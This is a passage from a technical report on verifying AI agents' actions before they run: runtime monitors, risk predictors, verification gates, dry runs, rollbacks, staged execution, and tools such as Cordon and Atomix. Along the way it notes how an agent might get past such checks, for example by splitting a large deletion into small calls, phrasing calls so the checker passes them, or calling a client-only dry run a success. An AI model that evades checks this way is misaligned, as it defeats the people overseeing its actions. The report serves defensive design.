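A rule applied to one call at a time can also miss harm caused by several calls together. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that organizes medical evacuation flights. The agent obtains permission for an aircraft to carry the protective medical marking, plans a route across the front line, changes the free-text part of the cargo list to mention ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. No single call breaks a rule, but together they use a medical marking to protect a shipment of ammunition.

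One program keeps a record of earlier calls and checks locations, the order of events and the meaning of text. It combines the three results before it lets a call take effect. In simulations of two military fields and one civilian field, the combined checks stopped every attack with no observed false alarms. With only one or two kinds of check, a substantial share of attacks got through.

The agent does not write the record, so the check is largely independent of what the agent claims. However, someone still has to turn each written obligation into a rule. Kekatos and colleagues also report that the protection fails if the program does not cover all the agent's tools or if someone can forge the evidence.

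### Language models that imagine the result

A *world model* predicts what follows from an action. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey, gives the usual form as

ŝₜ₊₁ = WM(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the current state, aₜ is the proposed action and ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted next state. A language model can play this role if the state and the action fit into a prompt. It reads, say, the current web page and the agent's next click, and describes the page that will follow. A simpler design skips the description and asks for a rating. The model in *OSGuard* (2026) reads the user's instruction, the current screen and one proposed action, and classes the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe.

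An early example of the fuller design is ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023. One language model simulated the tools, generating a plausible reply to each call, and another checked the resulting record for harm. This let researchers test agents on risky tasks without building the tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it identified could really happen. The method is less suited to checking a particular call on a particular system. The simulation would show the loss of 9,000 invoices, for example, only if the model happened to include the link between invoices and accounts.

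A better model does not solve this problem if the prompt leaves out the relevant facts. The one-word reversibility critic in *POLAR* receives no information about the state of the system, so it cannot distinguish a deletion with a recent backup from the same deletion without one.

### Rating the risk of web actions

In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can rate the risk of an action on a real website before it happens. Trained annotators explored 193 websites and labeled 4,939 actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk. A safe action, such as following a link, has no lasting effect. A low-risk action makes a minor, reversible change that affects only the user, such as putting an item in a shopping cart. A high-risk action has significant or irreversible consequences, such as sending an email.

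The high-risk label mixes severity with irreversibility, so a model that recognizes it perfectly may still be unable to tell which actions can be undone. To avoid doing harm, the annotators carried out an action only when they could not determine its risk any other way, so many labels record a trained person's prediction rather than an observed result.

The table gives the share of high-risk actions that two models recognized. It has two results for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, one for each way of presenting the page. It also has results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, before and after training on 1,982 labeled actions.

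| Test actions | o3 | Qwen before training | Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New actions on familiar websites | 43% / 41% | 20% | 83% |
| New websites in familiar fields | 47% / 51% | 21% | 90% |
| Websites in two fields absent from training | 32% / 39% | 22% | 67% |
| Rarely visited websites | 26% / 31% | 14% | 86% |

Training on fewer than 2,000 examples made the small model much better than the large one, but it still missed a third of high-risk actions in social media and entertainment, the two fields absent from its training. Zheng and colleagues would consider even a 95% detection rate too low for financial or legal actions, because 1 risky action in 20 would get past the check.

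GPT-4o-mini recognized a larger share of high-risk actions than any other untrained model, 56% to 80% depending on the test. But with one of the page formats, it recognized at most 22% of low-risk actions, probably because it rated many of them as high-risk. Models also overrated the risk of clicking buttons with alarming names. On one site, a model rated clicking "Checkout" as high-risk because of the word, although the click did not yet place an order.

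All the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better. A rating model is only partly independent of the agent it checks. It does not need the agent's explanation, but its input includes the same page, so both may miss a consequence that the page does not show.

### Whether a forecast makes the agent safer

Developers usually judge a predictor by how well the whole system performs. *SafePred* (2026), which predicts short-term and long-term risks, scored at least as well as an unguarded agent and three other safeguards on every measure in its main comparison. Results like this don't show whether the predictions were right or whether the agent used them.

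Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined these questions separately with newer models. In the main tests, each model forecast the effects of its own actions, so it was likely to miss the same things as forecaster that it missed as agent. The agent either worked without forecasts, could ask for one, or had to submit its actions to a check that could block them. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for office-style digital tasks. Each cell lists the scores for no forecast, an optional forecast and a blocking check, in that order.

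| Model | Keeping to limits on tools and data | Completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

The blocking check raised the safety score of all four models, while optional forecasts had little consistent effect. Blocking used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). In simulated household tasks, the blocking check raised the share completed with confirmed safety for only one of the four models.

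Zhao and colleagues also altered the forecasts given to the Qwen agent. Replacing the normal content with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. Reversing the forecasts produced the highest safety score, 90.1, but task completion was only 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a higher safety score alone is weak evidence that the predictor can forecast an action's effects. Accurate evidence, obtained by running each action on a copy of the system, gave a safety score of 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts.

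The researchers also had seven models judge recorded tasks. A model could be accurate overall and still miss many risky actions, because most actions were harmless. Several models recognized far fewer risks when the risky action was more than one step ahead. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) found a similar weakness with 1,000 paired sequences of ethical and unethical actions. Strong models struggled to tell from the opening steps whether a sequence would end in an unethical act, while people did fairly well.

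### Searching for evidence against an action

A model can also look things up instead of predicting the outcome. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* that it should search for evidence that the action is wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who came. The agent confirms the total and finds the guest list, which both support the payment requests it has drafted, but it never opens the message in which one of those guests canceled.

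Their method, BlackSwan, takes three steps before any action that changes something:

1. The model states what the action should achieve.
2. It lists up to five specific ways the action could be wrong, before it looks up anything new.
3. It tests each suspicion with calls that only read data, and marks it as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle yet.

A confirmed suspicion sends the agent back to draft a new action. Suspicions that remain unsettled do not block anything.

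Oh and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a simulation of nine applications with 457 functions. A task counts as completed only if every automatic test passes. The researchers compared BlackSwan with the same agent acting without verification, and with ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence that an action's requirements hold. The figures are for Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode on.

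| Method | Standard tasks completed | Harder tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 72.4% | 58.4% |
| ACCORD, rebuilt by Oh and colleagues | 79.4% | 63.5% |
| ACCORD, as its developers reported | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| BlackSwan | 88.3% | 84.7% |

BlackSwan also did best with three other models. To find out why, the researchers varied the method on the harder tasks, with reasoning turned off. The model scored 81.6% when it wrote down its suspicions first and then looked for evidence against the action, and 72.7% when it formed its suspicions while testing them. When it looked for evidence supporting the action instead, it scored 76.0% with a written list and 72.6% without one. Asking for objections therefore helped mainly when the model had to write them down before seeing the evidence.

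On three of the four models, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many of the harder tasks as the unverified agent, but used 1.5 to 9.4 times as much computation. It rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined. It objected to the final action, when omissions can still be corrected, in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. It therefore showed some ability to tell the two apart, but let the final action through in most failed tasks. Omissions remained the most common error, with 16.1 required changes left undone per 100 tasks.

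This method takes its evidence from the applications rather than from the agent's word, but the suspicions come from the same model that proposed the action. A model that does not consider linked tables when it writes a deletion may not consider them when it lists its doubts. Still, writing the list seems to widen the search. In 53.1% of its failed tasks, ACCORD never read from the application that contained the error, compared with 11.3% for BlackSwan.

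BlackSwan's check fails open, because after three new drafts the last one runs even if the test has confirmed a suspicion about it. BlackSwan also treats any GET request as harmless, since by web convention these requests only read data. A tool that breaks the convention would escape the check, like a tool with a false read-only label.

### A gate that combines code with a judge

*Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, which relies less on the agent's own model. Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 turns a company's written policy into program code and a list of yes-or-no questions. When the agent proposes a change, the code checks the records for facts such as whether a booking is less than 24 hours old. A separate model, Kev-27B, assigns probabilities to the answers to questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to the details. JevAct treats an answer as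 "no" only if the probability of "yes" is at most 5%. If the proposal fails a check, the agent gets an explanation and may revise it.

The researchers ran the same agent with and without JevAct. The most relevant test for this report is a set of 50 simulated airline tasks in which the agent changes bookings. With JevAct, the share of these tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts rose for four of six models and fell for two. The improvements were larger in 114 telephone-support tasks, averaging 16.9 percentage points across eight models. But the agent's main failure in those tasks is giving up too early rather than changing the wrong thing, and the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

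An experiment with GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks tested the parts of the gate separately. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Check before each change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every proposed change sent back once, whatever it was | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72.0% |

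For GPT-4.1, the content of the check mattered, and most of the benefit came from fixed code. For gpt-oss-120b, another agent, sending every change back once raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did. Sending changes back at random worked equally well. These results, like those from the scrambled forecasts in the study by Zhao and colleagues, suggest that an interruption alone can change results. A fair test of a predictor must therefore compare it with interruptions that contain no prediction.

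The researchers also gave Kev 260 airline changes with known answers. It caught 32 of the 101 wrong ones and objected to 2 of the 159 right ones. Better judgment would not have caught all the wrong changes, because 42 of them violated none of the airline policy described in the questions. A change can follow that policy without being what the customer asked for. JevAct also fails open, because after two revisions the next proposal runs without a check.

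The judge is cheap. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kev cost an estimated $0.0017 per task, and using GPT-4.1 as the judge cost $0.0231.

### Shared blind spots

Kev is a different model from most of the agents it checked, but its developer made it by further training one of them, Qwen3.8-27B. The gate sent back 0.03 proposals per airline task for the Qwen agent and 0.39 for GPT-4.1. Blind spots that Kev shares with the Qwen agent could explain this difference, but so could the agent's greater skill. Without any gate, it solved 74% of the tasks in all three attempts, compared with 36% for GPT-4.1.

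The overlap between the agent's errors and the checker's determines how much the checker adds. Suppose that 100 actions have a harmful side effect, and the agent and the checker each overlook it in 10 of them. If their errors are unrelated, both overlook it in about 1 action. If they overlook it in the same 10, the checker catches nothing that the agent missed. The checker's recall is 90% in both cases, so evaluating it alone cannot distinguish them.

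Using a model from another company may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. *Think Before You Act* cites work by Rao and Callison-Burch, which found that the errors of a decision model of the same type as Kev overlapped with those of ordinary language-model judges. A checker that uses different evidence, such as the database's own list of linked tables, protects better against a shared mistake than another model with the same prompt.

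### Why most alarms about rare harm are false

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 (1%) are irreversible. A detector flags 90% of the irreversible actions (its *recall*) and 10% of the others (its *false positive rate*).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not irreversible | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

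Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are right, or 8.3%. In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are irreversible, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

For half of the alarms to be right in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

Benchmarks hide this problem when they contain many more bad actions than ordinary work does. In Althoubi's shell experiment, four-fifths of the commands were invalid, and 97.5% of the full verifier's alarms were right. If only 1% of commands were invalid, the same recall and false positive rate would make about 9% of its alarms right. For Kev, 32 of 34 alarms were right in a sample where 39% of the airline changes were wrong. If 1% were wrong, about 20% of its alarms would be right, and it would still miss about two-thirds of the wrong changes. (With only two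 false alarms in the sample, the 20% is a rough guess.)

Applying fixed rules first can reduce false alarms. If code analysis could reliably show that 8,000 of the 10,000 actions only read data, the detector would need to examine only the other 2,000. At the same error rates, it would still catch 90 irreversible actions and miss 10, but it would raise 190 false alarms instead of 990, and 32% of its alarms would be right. Raising the detector's recall usually increases false alarms, so the company has to decide how many interruptions it will accept to avoid a loss.

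### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these experiments tested whether a model can predict every change a call will make. In WebGuard, the model picks one of three ratings, and the AppWorld and airline tests score the result of the whole task. A checker could do well on all of them and still fail to predict the lost invoices. Testing this would require a realistic system, including the automatic rules inside its database, and a complete record of what changed.

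Most of the scores also count all errors equally. Missing the deletion of a customer database lowers recall as much as missing the cancellation of a lunch reservation. A company worried about its largest losses would need to know which irreversible actions a detector misses. A detector that misses mainly unusual ones could be worse than its average score suggests.

The agents in the WebGuard, BlackSwan and JevAct tests had no reason to defeat the check. Developers who train an agent with a checker in place might teach it to phrase calls in ways the checker passes. Even a cooperative agent might split one large deletion into many small ones after a few refusals, because the small ones go through.

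## Dry runs, staged execution and trial copies

A language model may predict the effects of deleting 412 accounts without information about how those accounts link to other tables. A trial deletion does not require anyone to know about these links, because the database applies its own rules. A trial is therefore strong independent evidence of what an action will do, but only for the parts of the system included in the trial, in the state they were in at the time.

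### Sending the real request without storing the result

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many computers. It stores a description, called an object, of each thing it manages, such as "run three copies of this program". To change something, a client sends a request to the API server. The server checks the client's permission and passes the request through *admission controllers*, which can modify or reject it. It then validates and stores the resulting object. Other components read the stored object and carry it out, for example by starting the three copies.

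According to the Kubernetes documentation, adding `dryRun=All` to a request makes the server run every stage except storage. The client gets back the object the server would have stored, or the error that would have stopped the request.

Some admission controllers are *webhooks*, separate programs that the server calls over the network. If a webhook records every new object in a company's inventory, calling it during a dry run would change the real inventory. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* therefore requires webhooks to declare either that they have no side effects (`None`) or that they suppress them during dry runs (`NoneOnDryRun`). If a webhook that applies to the request has made neither declaration, the server does not call it and the dry run fails. The original design, Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), also rejected such dry runs but proposed a yes-or-no field, `dryRunnable`, for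 the declaration.

A missing declaration stops the dry run, but nothing in this procedure tests whether a declaration is true. If the inventory webhook's author wrongly declares `None`, the dry run will change the inventory. The host therefore has to trust whoever wrote the webhook instead of the agent.

The reply also leaves out several things:

- **Generated values.** Names, identifiers, timestamps and network addresses may differ in the real run. Kubernetes also warns against relying on any field that an admission controller sets, and a controller could set almost any field.
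- **Work that follows storage.** When a client deletes an object, the server first marks it with a deletion time, and other components may then start cleaning up. A dry run stores no mark, so the cleanup never starts and the reply cannot include its effects.
- **Later steps of a plan.** If the first step creates an object and the second updates it, a dry run of the second step returns a "not found" error, because the first step's dry run stored nothing. Kubernetes has no way to submit both changes as one transaction.

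Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so an agent that is allowed to preview a deletion can also perform it unless something else stops it. The `--dry-run=client` option of the command-line program `kubectl` only prints the object without sending it to the server, so an agent could truthfully report that a dry run succeeded although no server had checked anything.

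### Plans that compare a configuration with the current state

Terraform, a program from HashiCorp, creates and changes cloud servers, networks and databases to match a written configuration. Before changing anything, it can produce a *plan* that lists what it would create, change or delete. It makes the plan by comparing the configuration with a *state file*, its record of what it manages. Unlike a Kubernetes dry run, a plan does not send the requests that would make the changes.

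That record may be out of date. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* calls differences between the real infrastructure and the configuration *drift*, for example after someone has resized a server by hand. HashiCorp's *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state* explains that Terraform normally reads the real infrastructure before planning and updates a copy of the record in memory, so the plan accounts for drift.

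Some values do not exist until Terraform makes the changes. A new server has no identifier yet, so the plan shows "(known after apply)" instead. The same words can appear next to settings of existing resources. In an example on HashiCorp's forum, *Best practices for handling "known after apply" plan verbosity in TPF resources*, the plan lists a disk's size as changing from 10 GB to "(known after apply)", so an approver cannot tell from that line whether the disk will grow, shrink or stay the same.

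Unknown values can also produce false differences. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a case involving a *data source*, a lookup of existing information. If the lookup is configured to depend on something that is about to change, Terraform has to repeat it while making the changes, so the plan marks everything that uses the result as a possible update. If the lookup returns the same data as before, none of those updates happens.

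A dry run that omits a real change is more dangerous than one that shows a false difference. Agent-First CLI's *Faithful Dry Run*, an unsigned guide for people who build tools for agents, reports that Terraform plans sometimes omitted changes that plug-ins calculated only when Terraform applied the plan. The guide does not give dates or identify the versions affected. Terraform now has a rule against part of this problem. According to Mintlify's *execution plans*, which draws on Terraform's documentation, values that were known in the plan must stay the same when the plug-in plans again during execution. The rule does not cover values that were still unknown in the plan, so an approver could still get a result they did not want.

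Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, has a similar command, *what-if*, which sorts resources into groups such as "create", "delete", "modify" and "no change". Its documented false differences often arise instead because Azure fills in default values for settings that the configuration leaves out. What-if may then report such a setting as deleted, although the deployment would set it to the default again. Microsoft calls these results noise. Another group, "deploy", is for resources where there is too little information to determine whether their settings will change.

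False differences, like other overdeclared effects, add to consent fatigue. Someone who has learned to ignore false deletions in every preview may also ignore a real one.

### Running the deletion and rolling it back

A database *transaction* is a group of changes that take effect together when the database *commits* them. Until then, a *rollback* cancels them. The company in the invented example can use this to try the deletion on the live data:

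```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM accounts WHERE status = 'inactive';
-- count what is now missing from every table
ROLLBACK;
```

The database uses *cascading deletion*, which removes any record linked to a deleted one. The trial reveals other effects besides the missing invoices.

| Effect | Agent's declaration | Result of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts removed | 412 | 412 |
| Orders removed | None | 9,870 |
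| Invoices removed | None | 9,000 |
| Emails sent | 412 | Not tried |
| What the recipients do | Nothing declared | Impossible to try |

The count across every table is essential. In PostgreSQL, a common database program, the delete command itself would return only "412", which leaves out the linked records.

The emails come from another service, so the transaction does not include them. The company could generate them without sending them and check the text and addresses, but it would not learn how customers will react.

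Even inside the database, a rollback does not cancel everything. PostgreSQL takes invoice numbers and similar identifiers from a counter called a *sequence*, and a rollback does not return the counter to its earlier value. A trial that creates an invoice and rolls it back therefore leaves a gap in the numbering, which an auditor may ask about. A rollback also does not undo calls to outside services. If deleting an account triggers code in the database that tells a payment company to close the customer's subscription, the rollback will restore the account but not the subscription. Some commands cannot be tried this way at all. For example, MySQL, another common database program, immediately commits commands that change the structure of a table.

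Other effects never happen in the trial because the database delays them until the commit. PostgreSQL can postpone certain consistency checks until then, so a trial may succeed although the real deletion would fail. The person running the trial can have PostgreSQL make these checks immediately. PostgreSQL also sends notifications to other programs only after the commit, so the trial doesn't show how those programs would react.

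The trial can also delay customers, because the database locks the affected records until the rollback. An owner who tries to update an address before then has to wait.

### Trial copies of files and databases

Running the trial deletion on a copy avoids the locks and lets the company commit it, which also runs the work that waits for a commit. Copying a large database used to be slow, but many systems now use *copy-on-write*. The copy shares all its data with the original at first, and the system stores a separate version of a piece of data only when that piece changes. The database service Neon, for example, uses this method to create a *branch* of a database within seconds.

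The branch copies the data accurately, but not everything around it. It may still contain the live password for the payment company, in which case the trial would close real subscriptions. Cutting off the branch's network access prevents this, but the call then fails, and the trial no longer shows what the database would have done after a successful reply.

The shell tool `try` applies the same idea to files. It runs a command in a layered file system, so the command can read the real files but writes only to a temporary layer. Afterwards, `try` lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted and lets the user decide whether to apply the changes. Its developers warn that it does not block network calls. A command that uploads a confidential file would produce an empty list of changes, and the upload would already have happened.

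Developers have since built file systems specifically for agents. AgentFS, which the database company Turso released in 2025, keeps an agent's files in a single database file, so copying that file preserves the agent's whole workspace. *Cordon* runs each command in a temporary copy of the working folder, then lists the changes made there as proposed changes to the real folder. It blocks network access by default, and tools that need the network can reach only hosts on an allowed list.

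Because larger folders take longer to copy, *Cordon* leaves some out of its snapshots, including installed packages and `.git`, which holds a project's version history. If a command damaged that history, the list of changes might not show it.

When a system cannot be copied, a simulation has to use a model of it, and the preview can be no more accurate than that model. NASA's engineers used such a simulation before a Mars rover followed a route planned by an AI.

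### Holding effects back until commit

Trial copies do not help with bookings, payments and messages that go through other companies' services, but some providers offer their own previews. Trofimov and Novikov distinguish a *quote*, which gives the host the price without booking anything, from an *expiring hold*, which reserves a seat for a limited time. Either could have prevented the over-budget trip in their example, but neither is available in a negotiation.

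If the provider offers no dry run or trial copy, the host can still stage the request by holding it until it has checked the rest of the task. The preview then shows the actual request the host will send, including its recipient and contents, but not what the provider will do on receiving it.

*Cordon* stages whole tasks. It intercepts each tool call after the agent has chosen the inputs but before anything happens, and it treats the calls of one task as a unit:

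1. It applies changes to files in the temporary copy and puts messages and other outside actions in an *outbox*.
2. It records which results the agent used to produce each change or message.
3. It checks everything together against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the company's policy.
4. It either applies the file changes and sends the messages, or discards both.

The record in the second step matters when each call looks harmless by itself. In one example, an agent investigates an outage by reading logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and drafts a message to a team chat. A filter that searches the message for the key may miss it because the agent has rephrased it. *Cordon* can still hold the message because the record shows that its content came from a file containing a secret.

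The researchers tested *Cordon* on 45 risky workflows of their own design, which combined nine kinds of existing defense with five kinds of risk. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Imitations of the existing defenses stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the damage, while *Cordon* stopped all 45. In one workflow, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder where it was allowed to work, so a sandbox would not have stopped it. *Cordon* discarded the staged changes because they included more deletions than its policy allowed.

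The researchers designed both the workflows and the protection, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the protection would handle risks they did not think of. A limit on deletions is also a crude test. If the company set it at 100, *Cordon* would stop the removal of 412 accounts even if nothing else were lost.

*Cordon* did not lower the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks. The agent solved 90.0% of a set of customer-service tasks with *Cordon* and 87.5% without it, and solved all of a set of command-line tasks either way. On the risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without protection and 31.4 seconds with *Cordon* when an approver accepted everything. When the approver rejected risky changes, the average was 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped earlier.

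The experiments also included 15 trials in which a scripted agent made a mistake and *Cordon* discarded the changes. Work could continue correctly after all 15. Restoring the files with Git failed every time because it left behind files that Git was not tracking. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 trials but did not restore changed file permissions in the other 3.

*Cordon* makes no promise about tools whose effects it cannot observe. It either rejects them or records that an effect has crossed its boundary.

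### Sorting effects by when they can be held

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats effects differently depending on whether they are reversible. A small piece of code for each tool, called an *adapter*, classifies the tool's effects.

| Class in Atomix | When the agent calls the tool | If the task succeeds | If the task is called off |
|---|---|---|---|
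| Bufferable, such as writing a local file | Atomix stores the call | Atomix runs it | Atomix discards it |
| Reversible, such as a refundable hotel booking | The tool runs at once | The booking stands | Atomix cancels the booking |
| Irreversible, such as an email | Atomix stores the call | Atomix sends the email | Atomix discards it |

The second class includes compensable effects as well as restorable ones, and the hotel sees the booking before the task is complete. For a stored call, the agent receives only a message that the call is waiting, so it cannot use the real reply in a later step of the same task.

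Atomix also has to deal with several agents that work on the same data. It gives each operation a number that marks its place in the order of work. For a task *T*, let R(T) be everything the task has read or may change, and let e(T) be the highest number among its operations. For each resource *r*, frontier(r) marks how far earlier work on that resource has finished. Atomix allows the task to commit only when

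frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

which means that no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive. It also keeps a version number for each resource. If another task has changed something that this task read, Atomix calls the task off and tries again with the new data.

Mohammadi and colleagues ran workflows that a host should call off for one of five reasons, such as a tool failure, outdated data or a veto. They ran 100 trials for each reason and counted the emails that were sent anyway.

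| Method | Emails sent in error, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Returning to a saved checkpoint and repeating the work | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |
| Atomix, with the email in the right class | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older transaction methods got zero, as Atomix did, but they needed roughly 30 to 50 lines of special code per tool, while Atomix needed about 17.

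The fourth row shows how much depends on the adapter. The class is another declaration by whoever connects the tool, and Atomix enforces it without checking whether it is right. The adapter must also list the resources that a call touches. In a separate test, lists that were too narrow led to conflicting changes in 66 of 200 trials. Lists that were too broad caused none, because they only make tasks wait for each other unnecessarily.

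Atomix does not itself check whether a task's results make sense. Mohammadi and colleagues gave it 22 tasks with invalid results, and it committed all of them until they added a program that checked the results before the commit, after which it committed none. In the account example, Atomix could hold the 412 emails until the deletion succeeded, but without such a program it would not prevent the loss of 9,870 orders.

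The evidence on recovery from errors is weaker. The researchers gave an agent 30 customer-service tasks and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing, far above the rate they would expect in normal use. The agent completed 57% of the tasks cleanly with Atomix and 53% with checkpoints, a difference of one task. With six other methods, it completed 0% to 7%. Atomix did better than checkpoints mainly at stopping emails that should not go out.

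When four agents changed the same orders, unprotected runs had about five conflicting changes each, while runs with Atomix had none. Locking the orders for the whole workflow also prevented conflicts but made agents wait about 112 milliseconds. All these tests ran in a single process on one computer, and the researchers leave use across several machines to future work.

Trofimov and Novikov reviewed what Atomix, *Cordon* and four other systems aim to guarantee. They note that Atomix and *Cordon* handle unconfirmed calls only if the tools behave as declared. None of the six controls how outsiders react to an effect once it is released. Staging also cannot ensure that several irreversible effects either all happen or do not happen at all, for the reasons given under "What theory says about predicting and reversing effects". If the first of two payments goes through and the second keeps failing,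 Atomix can only stop and report which payment was made.

### When a correct preview goes out of date

Suppose the trial at 10 a.m. is completely accurate, a manager approves the deletion at noon and the agent carries it out at 2 p.m. By then, 15 owners have logged in and some have placed new orders. The trial showed what the deletion would do to the database as it was at 10 a.m., but the company needs to know what it will do to the database as it is at 2 p.m. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

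The first remedy is to tie the approval to an exact request. An approval for "delete the inactive accounts" could cover a different set of accounts at 2 p.m. Approving a list of the 412 account numbers prevents that, but the agent would then delete the 15 accounts whose owners have returned. The approval therefore has to record both the request and the state it was based on.

Kubernetes gives each object a version number, which a client can include in an update request. If someone has changed the object since the client read it, the server refuses the request with a "409 Conflict" error. The server compares the versions when it handles the update, so the client does not need a separate check beforehand, which would leave time for the object to change. The version number covers only that object, so a change to something the object depends on would not trigger the error.

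Terraform can save a plan to a file so that someone can review it and apply exactly that plan later, as a HashiCorp tutorial demonstrates. If Terraform's state file has changed in the meantime, Terraform rejects the saved plan as stale. A manual change in the cloud provider's control panel does not alter the state file, so this check would miss it.

In a busy database, if the approval depends on the version of the whole orders table, a new order from any customer cancels it, and the deletion may never run. If the approval depends only on the 412 accounts, a new order for one of them may go unnoticed. The company could instead track the 412 accounts and everything linked to them. This requires an accurate list of links, which the trial can supply.

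A simpler safeguard is an expiry time, which limits how long the situation has to change, though a customer can still log in one minute after the approval. In *Cordon*, an approval applies to one action and one recipient for a limited time. Cloudflare's *Actions*, a toolkit for agents on the company's cloud platform, can store a proposed action for days while it waits for a person's approval. It then runs the approved action once with the stored inputs. The documented procedure has no expiry time and doesn't recheck the system's state, so a developer who wants these safeguards has to write them into the action.

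For changes within one database, the company can close the gap almost completely by doing the last check and the deletion in one transaction. The agent starts the transaction and deletes the accounts. Before the transaction commits, a program that the agent does not control must compare everything removed with the approved list. If the two match, the transaction commits. Otherwise it rolls back, and the agent asks for a new approval. The database also has to prevent other users from changing the relevant records between the comparison and the commit. The emails need a separate check because they cannot be part of the transaction.

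None of these measures helps if the approver sees a false description of the request. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the people who approved the transfer saw a harmless-looking transaction on their screens and signed a different one.

### Comparing previews with outcomes

Developers can check whether a preview is accurate by comparing it with the real result in cases where a mistake does no harm. Agent-First CLI recommends that, every time they change the software, developers prepare a known starting state, record what the dry run predicts, run the real operation and compare the two. It also recommends that the dry run and the real operation use the same code up to the point where the effects happen. Separate programs tend to diverge as developers update one and forget the other.

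A test that compares a preview with the real run has to start both from the same state. Otherwise, differences between them could come from changes made in between as well as from errors in the preview. Something other than the tool should record the state before and after, because a tool that omits an effect from its preview may also omit it from its final report.

Let P be the set of effects in the preview and A the set of actual effects. Two shares summarize how well they match:

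|P ∩ A| / |A| is the share of actual effects that the preview included

|P ∩ A| / |P| is the share of previewed effects that happened

Suppose the company tests its trial deletion on two identical copies of the whole system. The preview lists 412 accounts, 9,870 orders and 9,000 invoices, or 19,282 removals. The real run makes all of them, but that night a scheduled job also deletes 412 folders of files that the customers had uploaded. The preview listed 19,282 of the 19,694 actual removals, so the first share is 97.9%. Every removal it listed happened, so the second share is 100%. Yet the preview missed every folder, and the folders may be the only part without a backup. The company should therefore also count the kinds of effect that the preview missed. It would have found the folder deletions only if it kept watching until the scheduled job had run.

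The comparison has to ignore expected differences, such as those in timestamps and random identifiers, but ignoring a field can hide a real error. For example, a test that ignored every field a Kubernetes admission controller may set could miss a controller that changes which program a server runs.

A perfect record in a small sample proves little, as with forecasts of rare losses. Even if 100 previews all match the actual results, the true error rate could still be about 3%. That estimate applies only to actions similar to those tested, so 100 ordinary deletions would provide little evidence about a deletion that triggers an outside service.

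Agent-First CLI suggests that tools report how thorough a dry run is. A tool could report "syntax" if it checked only the form of the request, or "state" if it also consulted the live system. It could also mark any effect it could not simulate. These labels would help an agent or approver avoid reading too much into a successful dry run, but they are again claims by the tool's author.

Published figures on how often previews match outcomes are hard to find. *KEP-576* describes tests that cover every known type of Kubernetes object and sets a goal of making a dry run's reply as close as possible to the real one, but gives no match rate. Agent-First CLI explains how to run a comparison but reports no results.

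Neither *Cordon* nor Mohammadi and colleagues measured how often a list of staged effects matched what happened after release. The closest measurement, by Mohammadi and colleagues, concerns reports made after a task was called off. They deliberately made some of the compensating actions fail and checked whether Atomix correctly reported which tasks had left something behind. It did in all 600 trials at each of three failure rates. With this reporting turned off, the system described 36 of 600 tasks as clean when they were not.

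## Tests of whether a promised undo works

A company can test an undo much as it would test a preview. It records the state of a copy of the system, makes the change there, runs the undo and compares the result with the record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other data over long periods, found that researchers often design rollback mechanisms but almost never measure whether they work. It also found no shared benchmark for recovery.

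In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published small tests of this kind on files, Git repositories, databases and browser tabs. They also defined classes for declaring how far a call can be undone, used them to label 536 tools, and replayed recorded agent runs to see which calls would have needed approval.

### Five classes and a rule about saved copies

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
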